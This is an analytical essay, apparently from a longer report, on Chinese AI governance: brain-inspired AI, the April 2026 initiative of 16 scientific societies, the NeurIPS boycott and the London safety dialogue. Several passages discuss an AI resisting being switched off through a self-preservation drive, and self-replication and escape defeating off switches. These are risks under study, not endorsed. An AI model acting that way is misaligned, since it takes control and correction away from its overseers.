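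Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make the most careful case for modeling AI on the brain. They argue that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and can cooperate. If neuroscientists found the mechanisms behind these traits, engineers might build them into AI. Mineault and colleagues also want to use the methods of neuroscience to look inside ordinary AI models, which wouldn't require a brain-like design. They concede that many of the proposals in this area are still at an early stage.

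Brain-inspired AI might not be easier to control, because brains are opaque too. In *脑科学研究的三大发展方向*, the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming (2019) wrote that scientists understood well how single neurons process information but knew very little about the brain's overall network, and had only a shallow grasp of thought and choice. A Chinese review of the field by 杨, 申, 李 and colleagues, *脑启发的人工智能研究进展与展望*, lists poor explainability as a fault of deep learning. Its list of the brain's advantages includes parallel processing, low power use, fast generalisation and adaptive learning, but not explainability.

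Better microscopes may not remove this difficulty. AI researchers already have far more access to artificial networks than neuroscientists have to brains. They can read every connection exactly, run the same input a thousand times and change one number to see what happens, yet deep learning is still hard to explain. A complete recording of a brain probably wouldn't be enough to explain it either. Supporters of brain-inspired AI need to show that the brain is organised in a way that people can understand once they see it. Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells are an encouraging example, but they belong to an early stage of vision, far from the circuits involved in making decisions.

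Mineault and colleagues point out a separate risk, that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce human weaknesses such as waging war, favouring one's own group and falling for manipulation. Self-preservation is useful to an animal such as a mouse, but an AI with the same drive might resist being switched off. It could therefore be harder to control than a system without that drive, even if engineers understood it better.

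Mineault and colleagues propose copying only the beneficial traits, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, and they warn that some approaches could increase the danger. Selective copying would avoid the problem if these traits can be separated from the harmful ones, but they may not be separable. People often cooperate to protect themselves or their families, so the same circuits could serve both cooperation and protection. Engineers would need to know whether they do before building the system, but neuroscientists have not yet established this.

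## What the Chinese Association for AI has said on governance under Dai

Dai's speeches leave most questions about rules open, but his association addressed some of them on 13 April 2026, when CAAI and 15 other bodies issued the *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance*. The official English title is a clumsy translation of 全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议, which means an initiative by scientific societies on global AI governance.

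### Who issued the initiative

According to an introduction from CAST, which the China Association of Children's Science Instructors reposted with the full text, CAST organised the work and "CAAI and others, 16 bodies in all" drafted it together. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* credits the coordination to China's science policy research association, another of the 16, though CAST's wording might suggest that CAAI took the lead. Neither account names the people who wrote the text.

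The Hangzhou Digital Economy Federation posted a list of all 16 bodies on a site where users upload their own material. The list is less reliable than an official notice, although four of the names also appear in Jiang's (2026) China Daily report, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*. Eleven are technical societies for automation, instruments, graphics, electronics, computing, communications, simulation, image processing, AI, command and control, and cryptology. Two others represent science policy researchers and scientific journal editors. The remaining three are the International Society for Digital Earth, the World Robot Cooperation Organization and an international alliance for intelligent manufacturing.

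### What the societies ask for

The societies make human well-being the guiding principle of AI research. They want researchers to collect examples of AI that has helped the public and to share the benefits fairly, while respecting each country's history, culture and social system.

The societies call safety the "bottom line" for both research and governance. The English version uses "security", but the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both meanings. The societies want AI always to stay within the range that people can control, which is the plainest sense of *kekong*. They also want ethics reviews to become routine throughout the life of a research project.

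The societies then list the present dangers: misuse of algorithms, false information, privacy leaks and the manipulation of models. They also list potential "systemic" dangers: loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape. They don't define these terms. In AI safety research, self-replication usually means that a system copies itself to other computers, and escape means that it gets out of the machines or network its operators have confined it to. Either could make an off switch ineffective, because stopping one copy would leave the others running.

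Much of the rest concerns relations between countries. The societies say that all states have an equal right to take part in AI research and governance, and to choose policies that suit their own conditions. They oppose "technological hegemony", academic barriers, exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable monopolies. They propose to help developing countries through joint research, training and shared platforms. They also support work towards an international body to govern AI within the United Nations framework, but do not describe what powers it would have.

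The societies also want better public understanding of AI and stricter ethical checks in academic publishing. They can influence both directly, and the journal editors among the signatories could act on the publishing clause without a new law.

### What a developer would have to do

Suppose a Chinese company plans to publish the weights of a new model, the numbers anyone would need to run it. In testing, its engineers find that the model can break into hospital networks.

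The initiative's most definite demands are that the company train the model on lawful data and respect intellectual property and personal information. Its researchers should also go through an ethics review, but the societies do not specify who reviews the work, what would count as failing, or whether a failure would stop the release. They call for research on the dangers and ask people to "explore" systems for risk assessment and early warning. The company could support all of this and still publish the weights immediately. It could even cite the societies' call for open sharing of research findings, which has conditions about intellectual property and data security but none about dangerous abilities.

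A rule that could stop the release would need a threshold, such as a score on a hacking test above which the weights stay private. Someone would need a clear duty to run the test, or the company might leave it to the regulator while the regulator assumed the company had done it. Outsiders would need enough access to check the result, since the company stands to make money from the release. A company that broke the rule would also have to lose something.

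The initiative has none of these. The societies do want a system that others can review, monitor and trace, but they want it for academic publishing. Cui Yong, one of the experts CADE cites on the initiative, raised the problem of who is responsible for automated decisions, but the initiative doesn't assign that responsibility to anyone.

Scientific societies cannot fine a company, so the lack of legal penalties is unsurprising. Even a state-appointed committee included no legal penalties or other means of enforcement in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But the societies could have proposed a threshold or a test for the government to adopt.

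The ministries impose firmer duties. The industry ministry (MIIT)'s draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* would require AI developers without an ethics committee to pay for an outside one. CAST was among the issuing bodies. Reviewers under the draft would also have to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the party-led social order, so the measures serve political control as well as safety. The government released a final trial version in April 2026, the same month as the initiative.

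### The ethics committee and the conference boycott

CAAI's work on ethics probably began before Dai became its president; his earliest known appearance in that role was in July 2020. In *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019), Xinhua reported that the association had appointed Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, to set up a committee and draw up guidelines. A later Xinhua report, *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), dates the appointment to 2018, and 侯乃禎's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022) dates the committee to 2019.

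Chen told Xinhua that AI differs from other technologies because many of its applications could be autonomous. In 2025, Dai instead stressed that current models rely heavily on human input. The two claims are compatible, because Chen was describing what AI could become. Their difference in emphasis shows that a committee head's remarks do not necessarily reflect the chairman's views.

In March 2026, other Chinese societies took a much firmer stand on a different subject, a submission rule at NeurIPS. The conference, one of the leading ones in AI research, had cited a US sanctions list in barring some institutions from submitting papers. Wang Feiyue wrote in *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (2026) that the rule affected more than 800 Chinese institutions. The Star reported in *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) that the organisers later said the rule covered only a specific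 US Treasury list.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March. The news site Huanqiu reported that the federation urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. Two days later, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference.

CAST also stopped counting papers from that year's conference as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. The Star overstated this by reporting that CAST refused to recognise the papers at all. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST said it would still recognise the academic influence of such papers by Chinese scholars if the relevant national societies had evaluated them fairly. The organisers apologised and changed the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion,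 apology* (2026).

Wang names CAST, the computer federation, the electronics and automation societies "and others" as protesters. CAAI may be among the others, but he does not name it, so the boycott should not count as a position of Dai's association.

The dispute helps explain the initiative, which appeared 17 days after CAST's statement. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) ends with a mention of the boycott. Readers in China probably took the phrase "academic barriers" as a reference to NeurIPS.

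### How much comes from government policy

The societies openly build on government policy. Their opening paragraph cites China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Its Chinese text already made humanity's common well-being the goal of AI, gave development and security equal weight, and called for more controllable technology. It also gave every country, whatever its size or social system, an equal right to develop and use AI. The idea of a governing institution under the United Nations also comes from the initiative.

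China's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, calls the 2023 text the "normative foundation" and the plan a move towards practical cooperation. The plan's 13 points, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025), include clean energy, shared data, technical standards and the use of AI in public services. On safety, the plan calls for risk testing, management that varies with the risk, emergency response, and research to make AI easier to interpret. It also backs a scientific panel and a governance dialogue at the United Nations.

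The societies add little to this on international relations. They mainly add clauses on publishing and research integrity, and an explicit list of loss of control, self-replication and escape, which the Action Plan does not mention. They are vaguer on testing than the government was nine months earlier.

Chinese scientists had warned about losing control of AI before. In 2023, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and foreign scientists agree on statements about AI risk. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. Geopolitechs reported that the scientists at the 2025 Shanghai meeting asked developers to test models thoroughly before deployment and to report dangerous abilities to governments.

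### What scientists agreed in London

The fifth dialogue opened at the Royal Society in London on 17 April 2026, four days after the Chinese societies issued their initiative. Yao took part with Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). AIR published the resulting statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The scientists warned that groups and individuals with very limited means would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for these abilities. A model above the threshold would have to be tested before deployment, and its developer might have to delay the release. They wanted a legal compact to back this up because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Trusted defenders would get early access to repair weaknesses before attackers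 found them.

This would give the company with the hospital-hacking model a definite reason to stop. The scientists singled out open weights because nobody can recall them after publication. For biology, they proposed levels of oversight like those for laboratories handling dangerous germs. The authorities would test the riskiest systems early so that developers do not make the most important judgments alone.

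| | Joint initiative (April 2026) | Action Plan (2025) | London statement (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A potential systemic risk, with self-replication and escape | No mention | A future risk, after cyberattacks and biological misuse |
| Thresholds | None | None, but different management for different risks | For governments and developers to set jointly |
| Tests before release | No requirement | General support for testing and evaluation | A requirement above the threshold |
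| International arrangements | A governing body under the UN | A scientific panel and a dialogue under the UN | Coordination among leading AI countries, especially the US and China |
| Penalties | None | None | None specified, but a legal compact |

The London statement has gaps too. The scientists did not give a figure for any threshold or say what would happen to a developer that broke the compact. Their task was easier in one respect because they concentrated on two kinds of misuse, while the Chinese societies tried to cover subjects ranging from poverty to journal editing. The societies also gave much more attention to countries with little AI of their own.

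Tsinghua AIR's report names Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as participants but does not mention Dai. It does not include a full list of signatories, so he may still have signed.

Other Chinese experts have spoken about extreme risks without going through CAAI. On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, joined American scholars at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. They warned of potential existential risks from AI, according to the institute's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). China also has a separate expert body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest call its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of China's most advanced AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025).

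### Do such statements change anything?

A sceptic could say that the societies merely repeat the government's position. CAST organised the drafting, its member societies must uphold the party's leadership, and most of the principles come from state documents. On this view, the initiative mainly lets the government present its foreign policy as the consensus of scientists.

Liang Zheng, who directs Tsinghua's AI governance research centre, gives scientific societies a larger role. He told Xinhua that they are responsible for building consensus, defining boundaries and offering solutions. They train people, help to write standards and meet foreign colleagues, so they can carry principles from government documents into laboratories. In one small example, the China Association of Children's Science Instructors reposted the initiative and urged science teachers to put it into practice, though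 it is unclear whether any did.

The NeurIPS dispute is better evidence that societies can influence behaviour. CAST set a date, withdrew money and changed what counts in a project application. The computer federation threatened to remove a conference from a list that affects careers in China. CAAI has similar tools, since it recommends journals and conferences and gives a national award. It could recommend only conferences that require authors to report dangerous abilities in their models, or refuse its award to a team that released a model without testing it. The initiative doesn't commit CAAI or any other signatory to steps like these.

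The sceptic is therefore right about most of the text, but the passage on loss of control may still be useful. Its publication suggests that officials don't object to the subject. A young researcher who wants to study self-replicating AI can now cite 16 scientific bodies, including CAAI, in a grant application.

### Why the text reveals little about Dai

A chairman might let his association join a statement like this because he agrees with every line, because he cares about one clause and tolerates the others, or because he sees no point in holding up a text that CAST has organised and that mostly repeats national policy. The initiative has no individual signatures, and CAST's introduction does not mention Dai.

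Evidence supports a claim about Dai only if that evidence would be less likely if the claim were false. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Dai takes self-replicating AI seriously, and that CAAI had a 95% chance of joining if he does and a 90% chance if he doesn't. Learning that CAAI joined should then raise the observer's estimate to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. The estimate will barely move as long as CAAI was likely to join either way.

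A speech in which Dai himself warned of AI escaping human control would be much stronger evidence, because not every engineer in his position would be expected to give one. A record of the drafting would also help if it showed that he had proposed or opposed the passage on loss of control.
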